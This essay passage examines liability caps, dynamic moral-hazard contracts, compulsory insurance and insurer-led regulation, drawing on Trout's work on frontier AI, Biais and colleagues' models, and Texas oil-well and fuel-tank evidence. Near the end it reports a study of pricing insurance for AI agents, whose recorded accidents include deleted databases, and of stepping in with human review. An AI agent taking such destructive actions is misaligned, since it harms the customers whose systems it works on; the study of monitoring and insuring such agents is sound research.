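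Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI. The disaster must be large enough to trigger an emergency response, and the industry must matter enough to the economy or national security that the government would support it. He considers the first condition met until someone can rule out the worst risks, and the second increasingly likely. A disaster might instead bring a regulatory backlash, he notes, and a developer that expects to be shut down has more to lose than one that expects a loan.

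An expected rescue acts as an unwritten cap, which a legislature cannot repeal. If the firm with $10 billion were certain that a rescue would limit its loss to $2 billion, abolishing a $2 billion statutory cap would not make it more careful. Firms can also lower the unwritten cap by making themselves harder to do without. A statutory cap at least sets the amount publicly and lets the state charge for the risk it takes on.

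### Does an insurer need a cap?

Trout (2024) begins his case for a cap by arguing that the risks of frontier AI are so large and uncertain that insurance premiums would be prohibitive if liability had no limit.

A policy limit already protects the insurer, however much the firm owes. A cap on liability is needed only if the law requires the firm to insure all of its liability, since nobody sells unlimited cover. The legislature could instead require a fixed amount of insurance and leave the firm liable for any harm beyond it.

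A better version of the argument is that a private insurer may charge more than it would cost the state to carry the same risk. In the model, a firm that takes ideal care has a 0.1% chance of an accident each year, so the part of the harm between $2 billion and $20 billion has an expected cost of $18 million a year. Suppose the law made the firm insure that part, and an insurer unsure of the odds charged $90 million. If the state could carry the risk for less, a cap at $2 billion might save money overall, as long as something other than liability kept the firm careful. If the premium is high only because accidents are likely, the cap just shifts the cost to someone else.

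A cap by itself also does not give a firm a reason to insure. Shavell points out that if a person with $30,000 in assets insured against the whole $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. A risk-neutral person in that position would buy no insurance. A cap set above a firm's assets does not solve this problem, which is why Trout combines his cap with compulsory insurance.

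### Keeping a useful activity going

Another argument for a cap is that full liability would stop an activity that benefits people who do not pay for it. Trout makes this argument for frontier AI, citing its possible benefits to others as a reason to keep premiums affordable. Showing that the activity is useful is not enough, because a firm already counts what its customers pay. If that income cannot cover the harm the firm causes, the case for keeping the activity going has to rest on benefits the firm cannot charge for.

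Suppose a firm that could pay for all the harm earns $90 million a year from the activity in the model, before the costs of care and accidents. Under full liability those costs are $112 million, so the firm closes. Under a $2 billion cap they are $66 million and it stays open, but society's costs rise to $246 million. The activity would be worth keeping under the cap only if it provided at least $156 million a year in benefits to others. A grant of a little over $22 million a year would keep the firm open under full liability, and would be worth paying if the benefits to others exceeded that amount.

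In this example the cap is an expensive subsidy, because it also removes much of the firm's reason to take care. A cap is the better choice only if the firm's care depends on something other than its stake, such as effective safety regulation, or if a grant is impractical. A grant may well be politically impractical, because taxpayers see it every year, whereas a cap appears to cost nothing until there is an accident.

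Allowing only firms that could pay for the worst case would be too strict. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of losses but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out people who would gladly pay the $100,000 and might take fairly good care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again warns that such requirements can keep out some parties with few assets who ought to take part. This justifies tolerating some firms that cannot pay in full, but not capping the liability of firms that can.

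### A cap above $200 billion

Trout also argues that a high enough cap would not reduce safety. He says that spending on safety against rare catastrophes is probably inelastic, meaning that it responds little to further liability. A cap far above $200 billion would therefore reduce activity without increasing care. He gives no data on how developers' spending responds to liability.

The claim matters in practice only for a firm with more than $200 billion to lose. For any other firm, raising the cap above $200 billion does not change how much care the firm takes or how much of the activity it undertakes, unless the law also requires it to insure up to the cap.

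For a firm that does have so much to lose, the effect of a cap depends on how much further care reduces the risk. Suppose the accident in the model would do $400 billion of harm. With a $200 billion cap, the firm spends $138 million a year on care and the annual probability of the accident is 0.01%. With a $400 billion cap, it spends $152 million, only 10% more, but the accident becomes half as likely. Raising the cap can therefore change the risk much more than it changes spending. The gain to society is still small, at about $6 million a year, because the extra care costs $14 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm.

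Trout's claim holds exactly if no amount of spending on precautions can get the probability below 0.01%. Raising the cap from $200 billion to $400 billion then adds $20 million a year to the firm's expected damages without making it more careful, and some projects become unprofitable. Society is better off without those projects if the remaining risk outweighs their benefits to everyone.

In 2025 Trout wrote that his gut feeling was that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thought the race for market share and their beliefs about what is at stake matter more to them. This is an untested intuition about two people, but the doubt it raises applies to every calculation in this section. If he is right, a cap would reduce these firms' care only slightly, but only because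 liability had little effect on it in the first place.

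## Can the threat of losing future business replace damages the actor cannot pay?

A firm with few assets may still expect large future profits. If an accident would cost it some of those profits, it has a reason to take care even though a court could collect little from it. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) works out how best to use this threat.

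The actor in their model is a manager who runs a business and starts with no money of her own. She can't pay for losses, so the principal, which could be a financier, an insurer or society at large, pays for all of them. The business can continue after a loss, so the principal can make the manager's later income and the size of the business depend on what has happened so far.

### The smallest penalty that works

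Losses arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year if the manager takes care and *λ* + *Δλ* if she doesn't. Skipping care gives her a private benefit worth *B* a year, such as saved effort. The principal sees the losses but not whether she takes care.

Suppose each loss reduces the value of the pay she can expect in future by *H*. If she skips care for a short time *dt*, she gains *B dt*. She also raises the chance of a loss by *Δλ dt*, which costs her *H* × *Δλ dt* on average. She therefore takes care if

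*H* ≥ *B* / *Δλ*.

This is the one-period condition again, with future pay in place of damages. Biais and colleagues call the minimum penalty *b*.

Suppose a business earns $60 million a year before losses, and each loss costs the principal $500 million. Losses average one every ten years if the manager takes care and one every five years if she doesn't, so care lowers the annual rate by 0.1. Care costs her $1 million a year in effort, so the penalty for each loss must be at least $10 million ($1 million divided by 0.1) to make care worthwhile for her. She has no savings, so the principal can penalize her only by withholding future pay. It must therefore keep her expected future pay at $10 million or more, which it wouldn't have to do if it could watch her.

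### Probation, growth and pay

If the principal needs time to recover its costs, the best contract starts the manager on unpaid probation. Her expected future pay rises as long as no loss occurs. After a long enough run without losses, the business expands, and after a longer run, she starts receiving a steady income.

Expansion has to wait because profits, losses and the benefit of skipping care all grow in proportion to the size of the business. A manager with twice as much to gain from carelessness needs twice as much to lose. Expansion comes before pay because both sides gain from a larger business, while pay is simply a cost to the principal. The principal doesn't postpone pay for ever because the model makes the manager more impatient than the principal, so each further year of delay eventually costs more than it is worth. (If expansion is very cheap, the business grows all the time.)

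When a loss occurs, the actor's expected future pay falls by the minimum penalty and her income stops. If the remaining pay is too small to cover a second penalty, she would have little reason to prevent the next loss. The principal then has to shrink the business, which reduces her temptation to skip care, until the remaining pay covers the penalty again.

### One firm, two losses

Suppose the business in the example cannot expand, the manager discounts future income at 5% a year, and pay starts once her expected future pay reaches $25 million. (Biais and colleagues derive this threshold from the other numbers, but here it is an assumption.) Between losses, her expected future pay grows by 5% a year because she is waiting for it, plus $1 million a year to make up for a 10% chance of losing $10 million.

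| Event | Expected future pay | Size of business | Current pay (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of contract | $15 million | 100% | none |
| After five years without a loss | $25 million | 100% | $2.25 million |
| First loss | $15 million | 100% | none |
| One year later | $16.8 million | 100% | none |
| Second loss | $6.8 million | 68% | none |
| After eight more years without a loss | $17 million | 68% | $1.5 million |

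The first loss takes away the manager's income but leaves the business at full size, because the $15 million she still has to lose covers another $10 million penalty. The second loss leaves her with $6.8 million, which is less than the $10 million penalty needed at full size. The principal therefore cuts the business to 68% of full size, where a $6.8 million penalty is enough.

If the second loss had come more than about two years and eight months after the first, her expected future pay would have recovered to $20 million and the business would have kept its full size. The principal never closes the business, but repeated cuts can leave very little of it. Without growth, the business eventually shrinks towards nothing, however careful the manager is. Growth can outweigh the cuts if losses are rare. At the same discount rate, and if expansion is cheap, growth of 1% a year is enough for a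 careful business that averages one loss a century.

### Why a careful manager loses pay

The manager in the example took care throughout, so both losses were bad luck. The principal knows this, because it designed the contract to make care her best choice. It still has to penalise her, because if she knew she would be forgiven, she would stop taking care and expected losses would rise by $50 million a year.

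The penalty is costly because it can destroy a profitable activity. The business earns $10 million a year after expected losses, so cutting it to 68% of its size gives up about $3.2 million a year. Even a careful manager who has just had her first loss has about a 23% chance of another one soon enough to trigger a cut. The best contract therefore uses the smallest penalty that makes the manager take care, and shrinks the business only as a last resort.

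An investigation could spare some careful managers the penalty. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, for instance, an independent panel concluded that BP's executives had not provided effective leadership on process safety. If investigators are right nine times in ten, as in the backup-pump example, the minimum penalty falls from $10 million to about $5.9 million, and a careful manager suffers it once a century rather than once a decade.

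### The contract as an insurance policy

Shavell's work on compulsory insurance suggests that a firm that must insure its whole liability takes no care if the insurer cannot observe the firm's care. Biais and colleagues also assume that the insurer cannot observe care, but they let the insurer leave a small part of each loss with the firm and limit how much business the firm does after a bad record.

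The slides *Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008) turn the contract into an insurance policy. The firm raises money from investors at the start and keeps a cash reserve, from which it eventually pays the manager. In the example, the insurer would pay $490 million of each $500 million loss, and the firm would pay a $10 million deductible from the reserve. The policy would limit the firm to a size at which its reserve covers the next deductible.

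The premium would also fall as the reserve grew, but only slightly here. If the principal discounts at 3%, the premium is $48.5 million a year before the first loss and $48.7 million just after it. The deductible and the limit on size account for nearly all of the policy's effect. A policy with the deductible but no limit would fail after the second loss, when the firm could no longer afford the next deductible if it operated at full size.

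The manager bears only 2% of each loss, and the principal pays the rest. The threat of losing future business can replace damages as a reason to take care, but it raises almost no money for victims.

### Licences, limits on scale and deferred pay

Several existing penalties resemble parts of this contract. Medical boards suspend doctors' licences, for example, and nuclear regulators can order a reactor to stop. Suspension is less precise than a partial cut. Closing the business for good after the second loss would cost the manager all of her $16.8 million, when a $10 million penalty was enough. If it is impractical to run 68% of a business, the principal could draw lots and close it with a probability of 32%. Biais and colleagues show that this is worth the same to the principal, but a regulator would probably struggle to defend it in court.

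Banking rules come closer. Biais and colleagues see their result as a reason to keep a bank's size in proportion to its capital, so that the bank shrinks when a large loss would take it near the minimum capital requirement. They add that capital rules are not enough, and that managers' pay should depend on performance over a long period and fall after large losses. In the model, one person runs the firm and bears the penalty, but in a large company, shrinking the business hurts the shareholders and may barely affect an executive on a fixed salary.

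The same logic applies to losses from bad loans. *A mathematical treatment of bank monitoring incentives* (Pagès and Possamaï, 2012) considers a bank that monitors a pool of loans for investors. The bank's expected future income falls when a borrower defaults and again if the investors liquidate the pool.

There is some evidence that people write contracts like this. Biais and colleagues cite research on venture capital, where investors often release new money only after a company meets agreed milestones, and on financially distressed firms, which often shrink. Their model fits the growth of firms less well, because it implies that large firms grow faster than small ones, when on average large firms grow more slowly. None of this research measures whether such terms prevent accidents.

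A limit on scale also works only if a smaller business gives the manager less to gain from skipping care. This is plausible for a company with many plants that each need inspections, but less so where the main precaution is a single design that costs the same however much the company sells. Halving such a company's sales would reduce its income but not the amount it could save by skimping on the design.

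### Will the principal carry out the threat?

The model assumes that the principal can commit to the whole contract in advance. After the second loss in the example, both sides would prefer to break the contract. The principal could keep the business at full size and leave the manager with enough to lose by raising her expected future pay from $6.8 million to $10 million. That would cost $3.2 million once, while shrinking the business gives up $3.2 million every year. But a manager who foresees the raise stands to lose only $6.8 million in the second accident, which is too little to make her take care.

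A government may find it especially hard to shrink a firm that supplies a city's electricity or that it considers important to national security. Shrinking the firm does less harm if someone else can take over the business. *Efficient Resource Allocation Contracts to Reduce Adverse Events* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies a principal, such as an online platform, that makes several suppliers take care through the way it divides customers among them. The platform can punish one supplier by sending its customers to another, if the other has room for them.

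The manager must also trust the principal to pay her eventually. Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, models a prince who must keep his governors from corruption and rebellion. The prince should defer their rewards, but only up to the amount they can trust him to pay. A legislature faces a similar limit because it cannot easily bind its successors to leave a well-behaved industry alone.

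### An accident that ends the firm

In Biais and colleagues' model, a firm can survive any number of losses. But if the first accident will close the firm, the principal can't adjust the penalty afterwards, so the owners' whole stake has to be in place beforehand.

The threat of losing future business can still be enough. The firm with the backup pumps needed at least $1 billion at stake to justify spending $10 million a year to cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If an accident would close the firm and its owners discount at 5%, they have $1 billion at stake as long as they expect to earn about $60 million a year after paying for the pumps. This holds even if the firm has no assets a court could seize.

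Some of those future profits may already be at stake, though, because when damages bankrupt a firm, its creditors can take over or sell the business, and the owners lose the profits. The threat of closure adds most when a liability cap would otherwise let the firm keep operating. The owners also lose the same amount from closure however large the damage is, so the threat gives the firm no reason to limit the damage.

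A failing firm has little future business to lose. DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi, in *Risking Other People's Money*, find that managers with poor results take on disaster risk even under the best contract. If investors can tell afterwards that a disaster happened, a large bonus for bringing the firm through it can deter some of these managers. Those with very poor results lose their claim to the bonus and still take the risk.

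Punishing a manager for a shutdown achieves nothing if she cannot affect whether it happens. Martin and Villeneuve (2021), in *A Class of Explicit optimal contracts in the face of shutdown*, model an outside event, such as a pandemic, that stops all production. Part of the manager's pay is a share of output, which gives her a reason to work. Another part depends only on how long the business ran, and divides the risk of a shutdown between her and her employer. If she is more sensitive to that risk than her employer, she receives extra money after an early shutdown.

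### A loss too rare to leave a record

The pump firm has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident if it takes care and an 82% chance if it doesn't, so the principal learns very little from a decade without one. The contract can still work because it relies on what the manager would lose in an accident, not on her record. But her pay must stay at risk for a very long time. An executive who leaves after five years has only about a 10% chance of seeing an accident even if she takes no care, so she will rarely face a penalty that applies only while she holds the job.

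Rarer accidents also require a larger penalty. If the same $10 million of care cut the yearly probability of an accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, the owners would have to stand to lose $10 billion for the care to be worth its cost. For closure to impose a loss that large, they would need to expect profits of about $510 million a year.

Supervision can make up for a stake that is too small. *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* (Chen, Sun and Xiao, 2020) keeps the random losses but uses a period of close supervision instead of a smaller firm. When a bad record brings the manager's expected future pay below a threshold, the principal supervises her until it recovers, and losses during that period don't count against her. If supervision is cheap enough, the principal should supervise her all the time. The result depends on supervision guaranteeing care, which few inspectors could promise.

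*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022) also treats the quality of the evidence as a choice. Under the best scheme, the employer fires the agent at the first piece of bad news. Bad news becomes rarer and more precise over time, so an agent who has lasted longer is less likely to be fired.

### Accidents of different sizes

In Biais and colleagues' model, all losses are equal for a business of a given size. Capponi and Frei (2015), in *Dynamic Contracting*, let the size of each loss vary at random and have the agent divide resources between ordinary work and preventing accidents. The agent's pay rises linearly with the results of ordinary work, but prevention makes the best contract nonlinear. Possamaï and Rossato (2024), in *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents*, report a mathematical error in *Dynamic Contracting* that limits which contracts the paper covers.

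In their own model, the agent is risk-averse and can make accidents less likely but not less severe. They ask when the principal would rather pay such an agent to stop working. If the agent is more impatient than the principal and accidents are small, any such payment takes the form of a pension. If accidents are costly, the principal may prefer to end the contract with a lump sum. They could not establish whether either is part of the best contract when the principal cannot observe effort. *Agency Problem and Mean Field System of Agents with Moral Hazard* (Mastrolia and Zhang, 2022) extends the approach to large numbers of agents, such as electricity customers whose combined demand can cause a power cut.

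A master's thesis by Chen (2015) considers a ceiling on the penalty for any one accident, which resembles a liability cap. A risk-neutral agent protected by the ceiling faces a harsher penalty for small accidents than an unprotected one, because penalties for small accidents have to provide some of the incentive that the ceiling removes from large ones. The approach therefore depends on small accidents happening and on the same precautions preventing both kinds.

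## Does putting an insurer between the actor and the loss make accidents more or less likely?

An insurer can make accidents less likely if the firm would otherwise have too little to lose and the premium depends on how careful the firm is. If either condition fails, insurance tends to make accidents more likely. Insurance reduces what the firm loses in an accident, but a premium based on care makes the firm pay for its own risk every year. That premium can reflect losses much larger than the firm could pay, but only up to the policy limit, because an insurer doesn't charge for harm it won't cover.

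### One policy, two insurers

In the model of the $20 billion accident, a firm with $2 billion in assets and no insurance has a 1% chance of an accident each year. Suppose the law caps the firm's liability at $5 billion and requires it to insure the full amount.

| Arrangement | Yearly probability | Care (a year) | Total cost to society (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1% | $46 million | $246 million |
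| $5 billion of cover, insurer observes care | 0.4% | $64 million | $144 million |
| $5 billion of cover, insurer observes nothing | 10% | none | $2 billion |

An insurer that can observe how much care the firm takes charges a premium equal to its expected claims, which are $20 million a year for a 0.4% chance of a $5 billion loss. If the firm spent $14 million less on care, the probability would double and the premium would rise by $20 million, so the cut wouldn't pay. The firm therefore takes as much care as it would if it had to cover the loss itself.

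If the insurer observes nothing, the premium is the same whatever the firm does and the policy pays every claim, so the firm spends nothing on care. The insurer expects this and charges $500 million a year. A firm that earns less than that has to close, so even an insurer that knows nothing about a firm's precautions can reduce risk by making a dangerous activity expensive. A firm that earns more stays open and causes $2 billion of expected harm a year.

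The cap causes much of this moral hazard. Suppose the firm held the same $5 billion policy but remained liable for all $20 billion of harm. After an accident, the insurer's money would go to the victims and the firm would still lose its own $2 billion. Even if the insurer could not observe the firm's care, the probability of an accident would rise only from 1% to about 1.03%. If it could, the probability would fall to 0.29%, because the firm would have both its assets and its premium at stake.

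The small rise comes from a second kind of moral hazard, which Shavell describes in his 2005 paper on asset and insurance requirements. A person with $200,000 who faces a $1 million liability loses everything in an accident, whether or not he has a $500,000 policy. But if the policy costs him $30,000, he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes slightly less care.

### How closely must the premium follow care?

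Most insurers observe some precautions and miss others. Under the $5 billion cap with full cover, the firm's effective stake is $5 billion multiplied by the share of any change in risk that its premium reflects. If the premium reflects half of the change, the effective stake is $2.5 billion and the yearly probability of an accident is 0.8%. At 40%, the firm is exactly as careful as it was without insurance, and below that, insurance makes accidents more likely.

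The break-even share is the firm's uninsured stake divided by its cover. A firm with $20 billion in assets would have the full $5 billion at stake without insurance, so its insurer would have to detect 100% of every change in risk just to avoid making the firm less careful. In this model, insurance can't make such a firm more careful than it would be without insurance.

Trout draws the same general conclusion from a wide reading of the insurance literature. He says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when it brings care and activity closer to the ideal despite moral hazard, and that how much it can do so depends on how distorted the firm's incentives were before it was insured. The distortions he lists include limited assets, the prospect of a government rescue, races for market share, safety research that rivals can copy for free, and overconfidence.

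Overconfidence can affect rich firms too. Suppose a rich firm is liable for up to $5 billion but believes accidents are a tenth as likely as they are. It takes as much care as if it had $500 million at stake, which leaves the real probability of an accident at 4% a year. If the law requires it to insure, and the insurer observes its care and judges the risk correctly, the premium makes the firm act on the insurer's estimate instead of its own, and the probability falls to 0.4%. Insurance reduces accidents in this way only if the insurer's estimate is better than the firm's.

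### Insurance or assets?

A legislature could instead require the firm to own $5 billion in assets that a court can reach. The probability of an accident would again be 0.4%, without anyone having to monitor the firm's care. But the firm would need to raise another $3 billion and keep it within creditors' reach. The extra assets would save society $102 million a year, or about 3.4% of their value, so the requirement is worthwhile if the firm's annual cost of holding them exceeds their earnings by less than that.

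Shavell compares asset requirements with compulsory insurance where people can't raise more money. In that case, an asset requirement doesn't make the people who meet it more careful, and works only by keeping out people with few assets. Compulsory insurance lets some of them in but makes them pay for the risk. Most of the laws he examined combine the two by requiring that a person's assets and insurance cover together reach a set amount. A Florida law on hazardous waste, for instance, accepts cash, a trust fund, a bond or an insurance policy.

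If insurers can observe how much care people take, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement. An uninsured person with $100,000 lowers his expected liability by $100 if he reduces the chance of a large accident by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of cover, the same improvement lowers his premium by $500. The best insurance requirement may still be less than the full harm, because some people who ought to take part can't afford the premium. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, which can borrow against their profits. He therefore favours full compulsory insurance for firms that endanger strangers, provided insurers can observe their care.

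If insurers can't observe care, either a minimum asset requirement or compulsory insurance may be better. Shavell shows this with two examples. In the first, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100 whatever anyone does. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15, so only those who would gain 15 should take part. To deter the others, the state must require assets of at least 50, but this also excludes people who would gain 15 and have less than 50. Full insurance costs 10, so requiring it also deters those who would gain 5, but it lets anyone who would gain 15 take part if they can pay the premium.

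In the second example, care costs 2.49 and reduces the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. A person with assets of 50 takes care, because it saves him 2.5 in expected liability, but a person with assets of 20 doesn't. An asset requirement of 50 therefore admits only careful people. An insurance requirement low enough for the poorer group to meet admits careless people. A requirement high enough to deter them forces the richer group to buy insurance too, and the premium leaves that group with too little at stake to take care. The numbers are finely balanced, and the example shows only that compulsory insurance can be the worse choice.

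Shavell also considers banning liability insurance. People who dislike risk often want to insure even if they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, and they may be more careful without a policy. The law already bans insurance against criminal fines and some civil penalties. After a catastrophe, though, a ban would leave victims with only the firm's own assets to compensate them.

### When care limits the damage

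An asset requirement may need to be stricter if the firm can reduce the size of an accident but not its probability. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and an emergency plan costing $10 million a year would cut the harm from $20 billion to $2 billion. A firm with $2.5 billion in assets could pay for all the harm if it had the plan. But it would expect to spend $30 million a year on the plan and damages, compared with $25 million if it had no plan and lost everything in an accident, so it skips the plan.

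Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, show that care in this situation is all or nothing. An actor takes the ideal amount of care if its assets are at least

*h*(*x\**) + *x\** / *p*,

where *x\** is the ideal spending on care, *h*(*x\**) is the harm that remains and *p* is the probability of an accident. Otherwise it takes none. In the example, the threshold is $2 billion plus $10 million divided by 0.01, or $3 billion. A legislature that required $2 billion, because that is how much harm a careful firm does, would admit firms that do $20 billion.

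In Shavell's model, where care affects only the probability of an accident, admitting some firms that couldn't quite pay in full is always worthwhile, because they take nearly ideal care. Kim and Koh find that excluding every firm below the threshold can be best, since those firms take no care.

They also find that allowing insurance improves matters, and that the required amount should then generally be higher. But their model leaves out the moral hazard that insurance would create. Its policies in effect pay a fixed sum after an accident, so the firm benefits from keeping the harm small. A real liability insurer pays only what the victims are owed, so the insurer gets most of that benefit. Unless the insurer can check that the firm has an emergency plan, the firm has little reason to pay for one.

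### Deductibles, inspections, exclusions and refusals

Each of the insurer's tools against moral hazard has a different weakness. A deductible needs the least information, but it can't exceed what the firm owns, so it can't make the firm more careful than it was without insurance. Under the $5 billion cap, the policy could leave the first $2 billion of any claim with the firm and cover the other $3 billion. The firm would then be about as careful as it was without insurance, even if the insurer observed nothing, and the victims would receive $5 billion rather than $2 billion. Since this policy covers only losses the firm couldn't have paid anyway, the firm will buy it only if the law requires it to.

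Inspections let an insurer base the premium on how careful a firm is. Some precautions, such as double-walled tanks, are easy to inspect, but others, such as engineers taking warnings seriously, are not. A firm that knows what the inspector will look for may put its effort into that and neglect the rest.

An exclusion removes cover for certain losses, such as those that follow gross negligence. It works like the accident investigation in the backup-pump example, but leaves victims without the insurer's money when the firm was careless. Some motor insurance laws avoid this problem by requiring the insurer to pay the victim and then letting it recover the money from the driver, for example if the driver was drunk. Under a similar rule, after a $5 billion accident, the insurer could recover at most the $2 billion that the firm owned.

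Refusing to insure a firm has little effect if the firm can operate without cover. If insurance is compulsory, the firm must close unless it finds a more lenient insurer, so the insurer has something close to the power to grant a licence. But if a lenient insurer exists and stays in business, its standards determine which firms can operate.

Insurers can also fund safety research, and they have more reason to do so if they cover more of the industry. Suppose research costing $30 million would save $10 million in expected claims at each of five firms. An insurer that covered only one of them would not fund it, but an insurer that covered all five would come out $20 million ahead. Trout (2026) makes the same point about fire in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. A fireproof house also protects the neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street has more reason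 to pay for fireproofing than any one homeowner.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

Scholars disagree about how often insurers do these things well enough to reduce harm. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make the optimistic case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They compare insurers to regulators, who assess risks and decide which precautions are worthwhile, and to courts, which verify harm and work out who caused it. A Cato Institute article on how insurance substitutes for regulation adds that the data insurers collect to set prices also help them find ways to reduce risk.

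Trout gives historical examples of insurers working to prevent losses. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged building in brick, and later insurers paid for standards for electrical equipment. Car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. After American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But machinery and working practices also changed in that period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to insurers.

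Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout cites their work for cases in which insurers failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with each other, or set premiums too low in order to win customers. Some insurers encouraged policyholders to hide information or tick boxes that would help them in court. Competition makes several of these failures likely. Most policies last only a year, so an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer, and the benefit, to a rival.

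Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff extended the criticism to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Drawing on the experience of cyber insurance, they doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce risk. Cyber insurers long relied on lengthy annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes stopped forensic experts from sharing their findings with the victim, because a written report might be evidence of negligence. That reduces the insurer's expected payments but makes the next attack more likely to succeed.

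Trout accepts this evidence but thinks the problems can be fixed. He says cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. He argues that laws requiring companies to disclose incidents reduce the temptation to hide them. Strict liability would also help, he argues, because a firm gains less from hiding its carelessness if it has to pay whether or not it was careless. (It could still hide evidence that it caused the harm.) He adds that cyber insurance is profitable even though premiums are based largely on crude measures such as a company's size and industry.

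That profitability shows that insurers can charge enough in total, but not that they make anyone more careful. If the premium depends only on size, customers pay more for doing more of a risky activity, but not for doing it carelessly. Trout recognises this difference and argues that crude pricing could still slow an industry that is advancing quickly. The $500 million premium in the $20 billion model works the same way, driving out some firms and leaving the rest with no reason to take care.

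Trout has a commercial interest in the outcome through his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. His position is closer to the critics' than the titles suggest, because both sides think insurance will not improve safety much unless governments steer the market.

New ways of monitoring AI systems may help insurers see how much care their customers take. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing insurance for the work of an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) from a record of its actions and the value of what it could damage. Their method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 in a simulated set of customers. They also used it on 1,000 real records of coding work to decide when to step in, for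 instance by calling for human review, and estimate that this reduced average losses in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

Xu and colleagues conclude that controls reduce losses and that accurate premiums only transfer them. This follows partly from their test, which used agents' recorded actions. Unlike a policyholder's precautions, those actions couldn't change in response to a price. The test also used estimated losses rather than real insurance claims, and it covered accidents such as deleted databases, which are far less severe than a catastrophe. Xu and colleagues warn that if one faulty update can harm every customer at once, an insurer can't spread the risk by signing up more customers.

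### Texas oil wells

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence on compulsory cover. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, a third party's promise to pay if the producer doesn't clean up after itself. The bond's price depended on the firm's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare firms that already had a bond with similar firms that did not yet need one.

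Many small firms left when the requirement took effect. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports an exit rate of 14.9% that year, up from 9.2% the year before. The rate was 28.3% among the smallest fifth of firms and 7.1% among the largest fifth. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5%. In a separate comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, the requirement raised the Texas exit rate by 7.5 percentage points.

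The environmental record also improved. After the requirement, the number of wells that departing firms abandoned without plugging fell from about 16 a month to about three. The rate of water-protection violations fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% after comparison with Louisiana.

Blowouts are the closest outcome to a serious accident, but the result for them is also the least certain. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared state totals before and after June 2001, which was nine months before the first bonds were due. Firms may have prepared early, or something else may have changed. He checked every other rule the Texas regulator introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found that most were procedural.

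The figures reflect both more careful drilling and a change in who was drilling. The firms with the worst records tended to leave, and most of their production moved to larger firms with better records. This shift is a benefit, but it depends on safer firms being available to take over. A bond normally protects the public, not the firm, because the company that issued it can recover what it pays from the firm. Texas therefore resembles the case in the model where cover adds money for victims and leaves the firm's own assets at risk. It provides little evidence about a policy that pays the firm's damages for it under a cap.

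The requirement has not solved the problem of abandoned wells. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). The energy research group IEEFA reports that the cost of plugging one rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026, so a bond fixed in dollars covers less of the harm over time. Large companies also pass low-value wells to smaller, less profitable ones, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). By the time a well needs plugging, it may belong to a firm with little to lose.

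### Fuel tanks, cars and small companies

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. When one state closed a public fund that had paid for cleaning up leaks, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, and leaks fell by more than 20%. In an earlier version of the study, Yin and colleagues estimated that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years, with a benefit of more than $400 million. Government funds typically charge everyone without regard to the risk each one poses, as the researchers explain in an article for the Cato Institute. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak.

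The study compares cover priced by risk with cover that isn't. It is good evidence that risk-based premiums work better than flat ones, but it doesn't show whether insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance. Leaking tanks are also easier to insure than catastrophic risks. Judging from the numbers, a single state had well over a thousand leaks a year, at an average cost of little more than $100,000 each, so insurers could learn from many past claims which tanks were likely to leak.

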